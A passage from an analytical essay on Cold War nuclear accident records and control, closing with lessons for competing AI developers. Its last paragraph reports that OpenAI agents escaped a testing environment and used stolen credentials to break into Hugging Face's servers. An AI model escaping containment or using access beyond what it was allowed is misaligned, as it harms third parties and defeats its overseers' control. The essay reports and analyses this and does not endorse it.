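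Much of the rest became public because outsiders asked for it. Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may take years to answer and can black out whatever they consider sensitive. The National Security Archive (2022) requested Stevens's history of weapons safety at Sandia in March 2014 and published it more than eight years later. Stevens had prepared a shorter version so that more people in the weapons programme could read it, but the Energy Department raised that version's classification to secret. Much of the section on Goldsboro is still missing from the released copy. Reports printed by Congress, such as the Drell panel's, are a third kind of source.

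None of these writers was neutral. Stevens and Brodie had spent years arguing for safer weapons, and the Defense Department had an interest in reassuring the public. But historians can at least compare the accounts.

Researchers have much less to compare for most Soviet incidents. Podvig bases his account of the 1983 false alarm largely on articles that Yuri Votintsev published in a military history journal in 1993 and on interviews with Petrov. For the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, he cites only Yarynich's book. His source for the warhead blown into the bay at Vilyuchinsk is an article published in 2008, some thirty years after the event. A history of the 12th GUMO published in 2007 mentions no accidents with shorter-range weapons, but it is semi-official and so hardly an independent check on the directorate.

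Russian sources can also exaggerate. The day after radars detected the Norwegian research rocket in January 1995, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this story, which no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed. There is some evidence that officials merely showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked, the day after the detection.

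### How many American accidents?

The official 1981 list of 32 accidents includes the statement "To the best of our knowledge, this list is complete." The list's history gives reason to doubt that. The Defense Department's first list, released in 1968, had 17 accidents, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). The 1981 compilers dropped two of those as too minor, so at most 15 of their 32 came from the first list. Only three of the 32 happened in 1968 or later, so the first list had left out at least 14 earlier accidents. The 1968 list's title, "Chronology of Nuclear Accident Statements", suggests that it covered only accidents that officials had discussed in public.

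Schlosser argues in his interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the figure of 32 accidents is arbitrary. By his count, 16 of them could not have caused a nuclear explosion, mostly because the bomb had no core. Yet the list omits a fire at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, in January 1961. An F-100 fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engine. The fuel ignited, and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft before firefighters put them out.

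The official list does include an almost identical accident at a Pacific base two years earlier, when the bomb's core was nowhere near the aircraft. Schlosser thinks accidents overseas were easier to conceal, and says both governments denied the Lakenheath fire. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the Pacific accident also happened overseas.

The Defense Department's definition of an accident excluded some alarming events. In 1962 crews at an overseas base unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert and found the bombs' arming switches closed. After months of work, an investigator on Stevens's staff traced the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming wire and bypassed the crew's controls. Stray current of this kind worried engineers after Goldsboro, but the department did not count the event as an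 accident because nothing had burned, exploded or gone missing.

Maggelet and Oskins count about 66 American nuclear weapons accidents, using a 1957 definition that also covers serious mechanical damage to a weapon, even without a fire or contamination. They complain that the official list leaves out four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the military had told the press about at least two of them. Their own count is also uncertain, because many of the 28 additional accidents in their table have no exact date, and for several they do not know what kind of bomb was involved.

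Counts that use broader definitions are much larger. Schlosser obtained a 225-page Defense Department document from 1967 that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents over the previous decade, many of them unknown even to Sandia's leading safety engineers. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) cites his finding that a 1970 report ordered by Sandia counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in "significant" incidents and accidents.

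| Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | First official list | To 1968 |
| 32 | Current official list | 1950–1980 |
| About 66 | Maggelet and Oskins's count, using the 1957 definition | 1945–1989 |
| About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents of any severity | July 1957–March 1967 |
| At least 1,200 | Weapons in "significant" incidents and accidents | 1950–March 1968 |

The last figure counts weapons, not events. Schlosser's book describes lightning striking a transport plane carrying nine warheads, which would add nine to such a total. Schlosser also says that many of the 1,000 entries were trivial. The large numbers therefore do not show that officials hid a thousand disasters. But the official count of 32 is a poor guide to how often a bomb came close to exploding, because it includes accidents in which a nuclear explosion was impossible and omits some in which one was possible.

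Critics have made mistakes too. The Center for Defense Information's comments repeat the 24-megaton error about the Goldsboro bombs.

### Why equal accident rates can look unequal

The number of accidents in a country's public record depends on three things:

recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × chance of disclosure.

Exposure again means hours of risky handling. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

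| | Country A | Country B | Country B with three times the accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of risky handling | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Actual accidents | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of disclosure | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded accidents | 60 | 2 | 6 |

A and B are equally careful in the first two columns, but A's public record has thirty times as many accidents. Even if B's crews were three times as accident-prone, A's record would still have ten times as many. Someone who knows only the recorded totals cannot tell which case is true.

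People can disclose only the accidents they notice. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a Minuteman silo in Wyoming found wires that had burned through in a fire five days earlier. According to Weaver, nobody had known about the fire until then.

The chance of disclosure also varies with the type of accident. A navy can hardly hide the loss of a submarine and its crew forever, but a few men could keep quiet about a warhead they had dropped in a bunker. Maggelet and Oskins count six Soviet accidents, four of them on submarines. This could be because only the accidents that were hardest to hide have come to light, or because submarines really were the most dangerous place for Soviet warheads. Comparing the two countries' sunken submarines is therefore much more reliable than comparing their total numbers of accidents.

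### Are the worst Soviet incidents known?

Podvig is confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, which is reasonable for accidents that killed many people or alarmed the General Staff. These incidents had many witnesses, and after the Soviet collapse, veterans could publish their memories with much less fear. Even the 1978 training-data alarm, which was embarrassing but harmed nobody, eventually became public.

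There are good reasons for doubt about accidents with fewer witnesses. Podvig writes that there were numerous fires in Soviet ports, and that it is not always clear whether nuclear weapons were aboard. In December 2011, the Russian submarine Ekaterinburg caught fire in dry dock, possibly with 16 missiles and 64 warheads aboard, but the government has never confirmed this. If outsiders cannot settle the question for a fire in the internet age, they are unlikely to settle it for one in the 1970s.

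The American experience also counts against him. The United States left the Lakenheath fire, which could have scattered plutonium over part of England, off its official list for decades, despite having a free press and a law for requesting documents. Soviet commanders had at least as much reason to keep quiet, as the submarine commanders' silence about B-59 suggests. When one incident is known only from a single memoir, others may be unknown because no witness wrote about them.

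Schlosser would bet that the Soviet Union had a number of Broken Arrows, citing its high rate of industrial accidents and the 1957 explosion at the nuclear plant near Kyshtym. These are sensible grounds for guessing how carefully Soviet organisations handled dangerous technology in general. But they don't show how often nuclear weapons were exposed to possible accidents, and Podvig stresses that the Soviet military kept nuclear weapons work strictly separate from the rest of the armed forces.

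The number of accidental Soviet nuclear explosions depends less on disclosure than other Soviet figures do, because other countries would probably have detected a large one from seismic signals or fallout. None is known, which is fairly good evidence that none occurred, although a very small explosion, or one at a test site, might have escaped notice.

### What do zero accidental detonations prove?

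No American accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Suppose that each accident had the same chance p of causing one, and that the accidents were independent. The chance of no explosion in n accidents is then

(1 − p)^n.

Statisticians often treat a value of p as too high if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

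| Cases with no nuclear explosion | Highest chance per case still compatible |
|---|---|
| 32 official accidents | About 9% |
| The 16 that Schlosser does not rule out | About 17% |
| 23 weapons exposed to fire, by Schlosser's account | About 12% |
| 1,200 weapons in significant incidents | About 0.25% |

These are upper limits, and the true chances could have been much lower. But they are far above Walske's limit of one in a million per accident. To show from experience alone that its weapons met that limit, the military would have needed about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

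The cases also differed in risk and were not independent. A bomb without its core had no chance of a nuclear explosion, while the first Goldsboro bomb may have had a substantial one. If the chances differ, the same calculation limits only their sum, which was probably less than three. If one accident had an even chance of an explosion and the other 31 had none, there would still be no explosion half the time. Bombs on the same aircraft go through the same crash, so 1,200 weapons are not equivalent to 1,200 separate trials.

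Sandia's engineers ran into this problem in the late 1960s. Contractors were giving them estimated odds of one in ten billion or less, but Stevens saw that no accident data could support such numbers. His group's tests on burned and crushed parts gave a better basis for confidence than the clean record, provided the tests covered the right kinds of damage.

### Luck and design

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who studies nuclear close calls, argues that official histories tend to leave out luck. If a crisis or accident ended safely, their writers assume that someone had it under control, which makes governments overconfident.

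The official American summaries support him. The entry for Goldsboro records that one bomb's parachute opened and that no explosion occurred, but omits that this bomb had gone through most of its arming sequence. The entry for the crash near Yuba City a few weeks later reads "safety devices worked as designed", although a battery in one of the bombs had fired when it should not have.

This reasoning also affected decisions. By the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not predict how likely some weapons were to detonate in an accident. According to Brodie's history, as summarised by the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* points out that scholars and the public often reasoned the same way. Weaver quotes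 the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued the opposite after the Challenger disaster, saying that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

The reply is that engineers had designed weapons to survive accidents, and that their work explains much of the record. In the 16 accidents that Schlosser rules out, there was usually no complete bomb, so the way the aircraft hit the ground could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The four bombs whose arming switches were closed in 1962 still needed other steps before they could fire. Schlosser himself credits the weapons laboratories and military discipline as well as "sheer luck".

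Both explanations can apply to the same accident. One way to separate them is to ask whether a slight change in something nobody controlled would have changed the outcome. At Grand Forks in 1980, the wind happened to keep a fire away from the weapons on a B-52. At Goldsboro, the switch that stopped the first bomb was a deliberate safeguard, but its designers had not protected it against stray current, so whether any current reached it depended on luck. Strong and weak links later reduced the role of chance in such accidents.

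For Soviet warheads, whose safety features remain largely unknown, historians cannot make even this rough division.

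## Regime type, organisation or strategy: comparing the two rivals

It is more useful to compare similar American and Soviet events than the two countries' accident totals, which would mislead because so much of the Soviet record is missing. In each pair of similar events, the equipment and the kind of mistake are roughly the same but the government is different. Five pairs have enough evidence to make the comparison worth trying.

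| Pair | What was alike | What differed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data in warning systems (Soviet 1978–79, American 1979–80) | Staff ran simulated attacks on live equipment, and a similar error followed within 14 months | The press and Congress pursued the American alarm; only the American remedy is public | Good on causes, poor on Soviet repairs |
| Liquid-fuelled missiles (R-16 and UR-100; Titan II) | Fuels that ignite on contact; at Tyuratam and Damascus, senior officers overrode people who knew the missile | Severe schedule pressure at Tyuratam, little at Damascus | Good for the R-16 and Damascus, poor for the UR-100 |
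| Naval weapons | Crews held the weapons at sea; both navies lost submarines with nuclear torpedoes aboard | Only the Soviet Navy lost ballistic missile submarines | Good for sinkings, poor for accidents in port |
| Treatment of operators (Petrov; Kennedy) | Each military praised a man and also reprimanded him | Damascus cost a commander his post; the R-16 inquiry punished nobody | Weak: a few cases, told partly by the men themselves |
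| Repair after failure | Both corrected their warning software after a false alarm | American engineers campaigned for safer warheads; no Soviet campaign is known | Good for the United States, patchy for the Soviet Union |

The two columns of events look more alike than they would if openness made weapons much safer. Podvig (2014) came to a similar view of the warning and command systems, writing that the two countries "encountered very similar problems" despite their differences. He thinks engineers can make a warhead safe by fairly straightforward means, whereas the sensors, orders and people in the larger system can interact in ways nobody predicts.

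But matching similar events also leaves out the biggest difference between the two records, the series of American bomber crashes. The Soviet Union had no equivalent crashes because its bombers did not fly armed.

### Assertive and delegative control

A regime's character should show most clearly in whom it trusts with its weapons. Peter Feaver, drawing on American experience, described two ideal types of nuclear control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep control of both the weapons and the decision to use them. Under delegative control, lower-ranking commanders have the weapons and can use them without waiting for the leaders. Assertive control guards against accidents and unauthorised use, but it is slow, and an enemy might paralyse the whole arsenal by killing a few leaders. Delegative control has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

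Feaver extended the idea to newer nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992–93), where he reasoned from general principles because reliable data were scarce. One of his factors was time-urgency, or how quickly a state believes it must be able to fire. A state that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack has a reason to delegate, whatever its form of government.

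Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, objects that every state must eventually hand its weapons to soldiers, or nobody could fire them. He therefore classifies states by when they do so. Delegative states do it in peacetime, and assertive states do it late in a crisis. "Conditional" states fall in between. They keep control at the centre in peacetime but assemble their weapons and pass them down as soon as a crisis begins. This can be dangerous because an enemy may mistake the preparations for an attack.

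Neither superpower controlled all its nuclear weapons in the same way. American submarine crews could physically fire at any time, while American bombs in Europe acquired coded locks after 1962. The Soviet Union kept its bombs in storage and, from the 1970s, made its silo missiles physically unable to launch in peacetime, yet the submarine B-59 went to sea with a nuclear torpedo that had no lock. Although one country was a democracy and the other a dictatorship, they made much the same choice for submarines, where radio contact was poor.

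### Blair's comparison of the two command systems

Overall, the Soviet system leaned towards assertive control and the American one towards delegation. In *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993), Blair judged the Soviet command system to be generally more tightly controlled, though also very vulnerable. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for a US commission on missile threats, he added that its safety features "often exceeded U.S. standards". In *MAD Fiction* (2014), his review of Schlosser's book, he writes that Soviet leaders avoided predelegation because it was "anathema" to a political culture of centralised control.

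Blair's account of the American side counts against the expectation that elected governments control their armed forces more firmly than unelected ones. He describes SAC's planners as "defying civilian oversight". The president would have chosen a nuclear attack from a "black book" that a military aide carried, but Blair says the senior civilians responsible for the war plan could not examine the book until Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, insisted. General Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he could order a launch himself if he lost contact with Kennedy. Kennedy had neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters of permission, so it was unclear whether Power was right.

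Blair was a former insider with strong views, and he gives no source for some of these claims. But the evidence for predelegation does not depend on his word, and predelegation alone shows that an open society can have loose control of its weapons.

Central control protected the Soviet Union better against a disloyal captain than against disloyal leaders. According to Blair, the normal chain of command broke during the attempted coup of August 1991, and for three days the power to launch rested with the chief of the General Staff and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had joined the coup. Blair also writes that the General Staff held the launch codes and could have used them without political approval. In Podvig's account, the leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which would have made such a launch harder.

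Soviet engineers also built a way for top commanders to fire some newer missiles remotely, without the crews. Blair told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that they "went fairly overboard" with automation in the early 1980s. Remote launch removed the risk that a crew would fire on its own, but also the crew's chance to notice a mistake. Officers at nearly all the Rocket Forces' command centres had caught such a mistake in the 1970s, when they recognised an alert order as false and ignored it.

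### Did Soviet leaders centralise because they feared a coup?

Arceneaux gives three reasons why a ruler who fears a coup would keep nuclear weapons under central control. It denies resources and independence to possible rivals, it reserves the prestige of the weapons for the regime, and it keeps them away from people who might seize them. A stronger army next door pulls the other way, because a state that could lose a conventional war quickly wants its commanders able to use nuclear weapons early. His theory combines the two pressures:

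| | Regime faces threats at home | Regime is secure at home |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger enemy next door | Conditional | Delegative |
| No such enemy | Assertive | Depends on how independent the military is |

Arceneaux developed this theory for smaller nuclear powers, but it fits both superpowers reasonably well. Neither had to fear a quick conventional conquest of its homeland. The United States was secure at home and SAC was very independent, so the theory predicts delegation. For the Soviet Union, it predicts assertive control if leaders feared their generals, but also if they did not fear them and simply gave them little independence. Assertive control therefore cannot show whether Soviet leaders feared their generals.

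The timing is a little more informative. Silo missiles got their warheads once they could stay ready for long periods, as one would expect if the original reason for central custody was technical. But within a few years engineers had designed a physical block on launching, so the leaders replaced the barrier they had given up. Distrust explains that better than technical need does, although any government might want protection against a mistaken launch.

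Soviet bombs for aircraft stayed in storage long after crews could have kept them on the runway. This could reflect distrust, the Soviet expectation of a long crisis before any war, or habit. Arceneaux and Feaver's *The Fulcrum of Fragility* found that Britain and France kept early arrangements for decades after the original reasons had weakened. The 12th GUMO, which existed to look after warheads, would have had little reason to propose handing them over.

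The Soviet navy is the hardest case for the coup explanation. Leaders who kept bombs from their pilots for fear of disloyalty were still willing to send nuclear torpedoes across the Atlantic with captains they could barely reach by radio.

### Britain, France, China and India

Other nuclear powers can help test these explanations, at least for who controls the weapons. In Britain, the air force could prepare its nuclear bombers for use without civilian direction, and the armed forces successfully resisted coded locks. Each prime minister leaves a letter aboard every missile submarine telling its commander what to do if contact with the government is lost. China stores warheads apart from missiles, and a political commissar oversees them. India is a useful comparison because it has an elected government but controls its weapons nearly as tightly as China does.

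| Country | Government | Planned use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (today) | Democracy | Late | Delegative |
| France (Cold War) | Democracy | Early | Delegative |
| India | Democracy | Late | Assertive |
| China | One-party state | Late | Assertive |

The rule that democracies delegate and one-party states do not fits three of the four states, but not India. The rule that states delegate if they plan to use nuclear weapons early, and otherwise do not, also fits three, but not Britain.

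The armed forces' influence over nuclear decisions explains these cases better, since it was high in Britain and low in India and China. But Arceneaux and Feaver found that it does not explain Israel or apartheid South Africa, where powerful militaries did not get control of the weapons. Fear of a coup also explains only some cases. It fits South Africa, and China during the Cultural Revolution, but France did not tighten control accordingly after a 1961 coup attempt that directly affected its nuclear programme.

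These cases are evidence against a simple link between dictatorship and tight control, but they do not show how often each country dropped, burned or lost a weapon.

### Habits the two militaries shared

The organisational explanation explains concealment well. At Malmstrom and after the B-59 incident, people hid a possible breach of nuclear discipline from their own superiors. A free press does little to prevent this kind of concealment, which differs from a government hiding an accident from the public.

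Public reassurances were also similar in the two countries. After the Damascus accident, the secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate", as Sagan recounts in The American Scholar. Verkhovtsev similarly claimed that no Soviet warhead was ever in an accident.

The idea that both countries always blamed junior staff has less support, since Moser lost his command and the Soviet commission reportedly blamed Oko's software. The R-16's managers clearly put the mission before safety when they refused to drain a leaking missile, as did the US Air Force when it wanted to bypass a safety device on the B61-5 bomb. But officials who put safety first produce fewer dramatic stories, so a handful of such cases cannot show how common it was to put the mission first.

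Podvig suggests that Soviet officers' distrust of their warning equipment made the system safer. They had seen so many malfunctions that they tended to read an ambiguous signal as another fault. NORAD's staff, by contrast, repeatedly expressed high confidence in a radar that had detected a falling rocket body. The Soviet officers' distrust would, however, have been a liability in a real attack.

The main weakness of the organisational explanation is that it predicts similar behaviour in the two countries. It can explain secrecy in both, but not why only the United States flew hydrogen bombs over Spain.

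### Fear of surprise attack

Strategy explains that difference directly, since SAC feared a surprise attack while Soviet planners thought enough of their forces would survive one.

How many weapons each side needed depended on what it meant to destroy. Blair writes that SAC's target list peaked in 1986 at about 16,000 targets, and that covering them required putting every available weapon on alert and launching either first or on warning. A Soviet document that Podvig cites suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but estimated that these could still hit 80 targets in the United States. A country satisfied with hitting 80 targets is under less pressure to launch its missiles before they are destroyed.

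Blair rejects this contrast, at least for the later Cold War. He argues that neither side could risk waiting out an attack, because a few warheads could have killed its leaders or cut their communications, and that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. Podvig says Soviet planners considered and turned down launch on warning around 1970, and that it did not become their normal procedure in the 1980s either.

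*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on Podvig's website, names a counterstrike or launch on warning as the main Soviet option, but adds that leaders would have made that decision only in response to a nuclear strike. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about terms. The disagreement matters a great deal for the danger of false alarms in the 1980s but very little for bomber accidents, since nobody disputes that Soviet bombs stayed in storage.

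Part of what looks like the effect of American strategy may also have been the effect of a powerful organisation, SAC. According to Blair, SAC assigned critical targets to missiles that would survive only if they were launched on warning, which left presidents with little real choice. Lee Butler, who later commanded SAC, said the result "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Arceneaux argues that armed forces generally prefer offensive plans because such plans bring them money and independence.

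### Too many differences for two countries

The United States and the Soviet Union differed in government, strategy, geography and technology all at once. Even if historians knew both accident rates exactly, they would have only this:

difference in accident rates = effect of regime + effect of strategy + effect of geography + effect of technology.

A single comparison between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot show how much each of four possible causes contributed to the differences between them. The comparison is consistent both with the view that regime type explains everything and with the view that it explains nothing. The causes also influence one another, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

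Comparisons within a country help because they hold the form of government constant. American bombers before and after 1968 are the best example. The official list has 29 accidents from 1950 to 1967, or 1.6 a year, and three from 1968 to 1980. Only one of those three involved a bomber, the crash at Thule that ended the armed patrols.

The list is incomplete (it leaves out the 1980 fire at Grand Forks, for example), but nearly twenty accidents after 1967 would have to be missing for there to have been no real fall. Many of the early accidents happened before airborne alert began, so better aircraft and fewer flights of other kinds must account for some of the improvement. Even so, the country had the same constitution, and SAC was still in charge of the bombers. The main changes were in what the crews flew and how often they carried nuclear weapons.

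The Soviet services show a similar pattern. The navy and the Strategic Rocket Forces answered to the same party and worked under the same secrecy, yet the Russian Nuclear Forces Project finds that most known accidents were naval. Apart from the two silo explosions of 1967, it knows of no accounts of serious trouble with land-based ICBMs, including mobile ones, although some mobile launchers reportedly rolled over. A rolled launcher is easier to hide than a sunken submarine, so the true gap between the two services may be smaller. But regime type cannot explain that gap, and warheads are plainly less safe on a moving submarine full of liquid fuel than in a silo.

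SAC and Sandia served the same government but disagreed for sixteen years about the same weapons. SAC had to be ready to fight, while Sandia's engineers would have had to explain why a bomb went off. Even at Sandia, two vice presidents opposed the campaign at first. Behaviour evidently differs between organisations and also depends on a person's job within one.

Sandia's engineers could also take their argument to Senator Glenn once their superiors had stopped listening. Engineers at the Soviet design institutes may have been equally worried, but they had no comparable legislator to brief.

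### Accident rates, disclosure and repair

Separating the questions of accidents, disclosure and repairs makes much of the argument about regime type easier to assess, because a government can affect each differently.

The number of accidents depended mostly on how each country deployed its weapons. The evidence for this is strongest for bombers and fairly good for submarines. Any effect of regime type was probably indirect. For example, the Soviet dictatorship's distrust of its officers may have helped to keep bombs in their bunkers, which would have made accidents less likely.

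Openness made the clearest difference to disclosure. American newspapers reported the NORAD alarm of November 1979 soon after it happened. Soviet readers waited 29 years to learn of the R-16 explosion, and the B-59 story took 33 years to reach a Russian newspaper. Podvig's source for the training-data alarm of 1978 is a book published in 2003.

Americans generally learned of an accident quickly, but it took much longer for them to learn how dangerous it had been. People near Goldsboro knew about the crash, but the detailed technical papers took half a century to come out. The United States could be nearly as secretive as the Soviet Union about accidents abroad, such as the fire at Lakenheath. The Soviet Union announced the K-219 accident promptly, which suggests that a new leader could make the country more open about accidents without a change of regime.

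Repair is the hardest of the three to compare because the surviving evidence makes the Soviet record look better than it was. The known Soviet repairs, to silo procedures after 1967 and to Oko after 1983, do not look slow compared with the American ones, but officials and veterans tend to write about the faults they fixed. A dangerous flaw in a Soviet warhead that nobody ever corrected would probably have left no public trace, whereas the SRAM-A's flaws are famous because people complained about them.

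In the United States, how quickly safety problems were fixed depended heavily on how much the fix would reduce military capability. NORAD could correct its warning messages within months without weakening its ability to detect an attack, whereas the Navy never accepted the loss of missile performance that a safer W88 would have required. Soviet commanders faced the same kind of choice, and the investigators of the R-16 disaster wanted flight tests to resume within weeks of it.

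## What the nuclear record implies for AI developers in competition

American officials repaired nuclear safety faults quickly when doing so sacrificed little military capability, and delayed repairs that sacrificed more. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice, because a company that spends time on safety may fall behind its rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

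Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of the American company OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". That comparison is about speed, but the nuclear accident record is more useful as evidence of how organisations behave when safety competes with being ready first.

### Accident theory applied to AI

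Researchers were applying theories of nuclear and industrial accidents to AI by 2018. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses normal accident theory, including its dilemma over central control. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) draws on the more optimistic school, arguing that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws on both schools. These works show that the theories can be applied to AI, but they are not evidence that the theories' predictions will hold there.

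Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools start their analysis too late. Armed forces often outsource software to contractors and give its future users little say, so an accident's cause may predate it by years. NORAD's history fits this well, since the decision that left it with inadequate computers dated from 1970. Nancy Leveson, an earlier critic of both schools, similarly wrote in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) that well-investigated disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, owed at least as much to social and organisational factors as to technical ones.

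Requiring a human to approve any decision in which AI could do great harm guarantees little, as the false alarms of June 1980 show. SAC's duty officer could check sensor data that showed no launches but still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft, and SAC did so again three days later. A person who approves an AI system's recommendation needs independent evidence, enough time to examine it, and permission to conclude that the machine is wrong.

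### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry about competition as a small mathematical model, years before today's AI companies were racing each other.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

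A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
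2. It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1 and there are two teams, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

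The same formulas, still with μ = 1, show what happens when the teams know more or dislike each other less:

| Teams | e = 1, no team knows any capability | e = 1, every team knows its own capability | e = 0.5, no team knows any capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

These figures follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. What matters is the direction. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous here, and so does knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. (Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.)

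The Cold War supports some of this. The US Navy accepted a less safe explosive in the Trident II warhead to get more range, which is the same trade the teams in the model make. But the model's result about information looks doubtful as a historical lesson. Its teams either know the truth or know nothing, while in 1960 the US Air Force believed an exaggerated forecast of Soviet missiles, which helped to justify flying armed bombers. Better information would have weakened the case for those riskier flights.

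Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, argues that safety can also help a company compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which safe practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. Amodei says other companies became much more interested in a practice once a few job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. This evidence is anecdotal, and he has a company to promote. He also accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real". Both effects probably exist, and the nuclear record suggests that the pressure to lower standards is stronger when a safety measure reduces performance.

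### How much time does one company's delay buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.

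*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives two main reasons for the pause. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No accident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

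Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research at the company continues while the pretraining run is delayed.

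Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much later superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive under such rules.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
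|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | – |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in it would affect both sets of estimates. They explain that a waiting period gains so little time because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

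In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) ridicules the promised 14-day waiting period, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland is kinder about the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

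Anthropic's stated aim in delaying for six weeks was a safer and better guarded model, so the length of the delay is only a partial measure of its value. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether it achieved that aim. The delay compares well with SAC's record in one respect, because Anthropic acted before an accident. SAC took the weapons off its airborne bombers only after the Thule crash, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July had forced his company to pause its training. But Anthropic gave up something it could do without, much as the Pentagon did when it took one missile off alert and kept the bombers on alert.

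Restraint by one party also achieves less than it did in the nuclear case. The Soviet Union could avoid bomber crashes by leaving its bombs in storage, whatever the Americans did. An AI company can reduce its own accidents through restraint, but not the danger from what its rivals build. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a pause would therefore need leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

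### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The breach that alarmed Altman happened during a cybersecurity test. A group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from their testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

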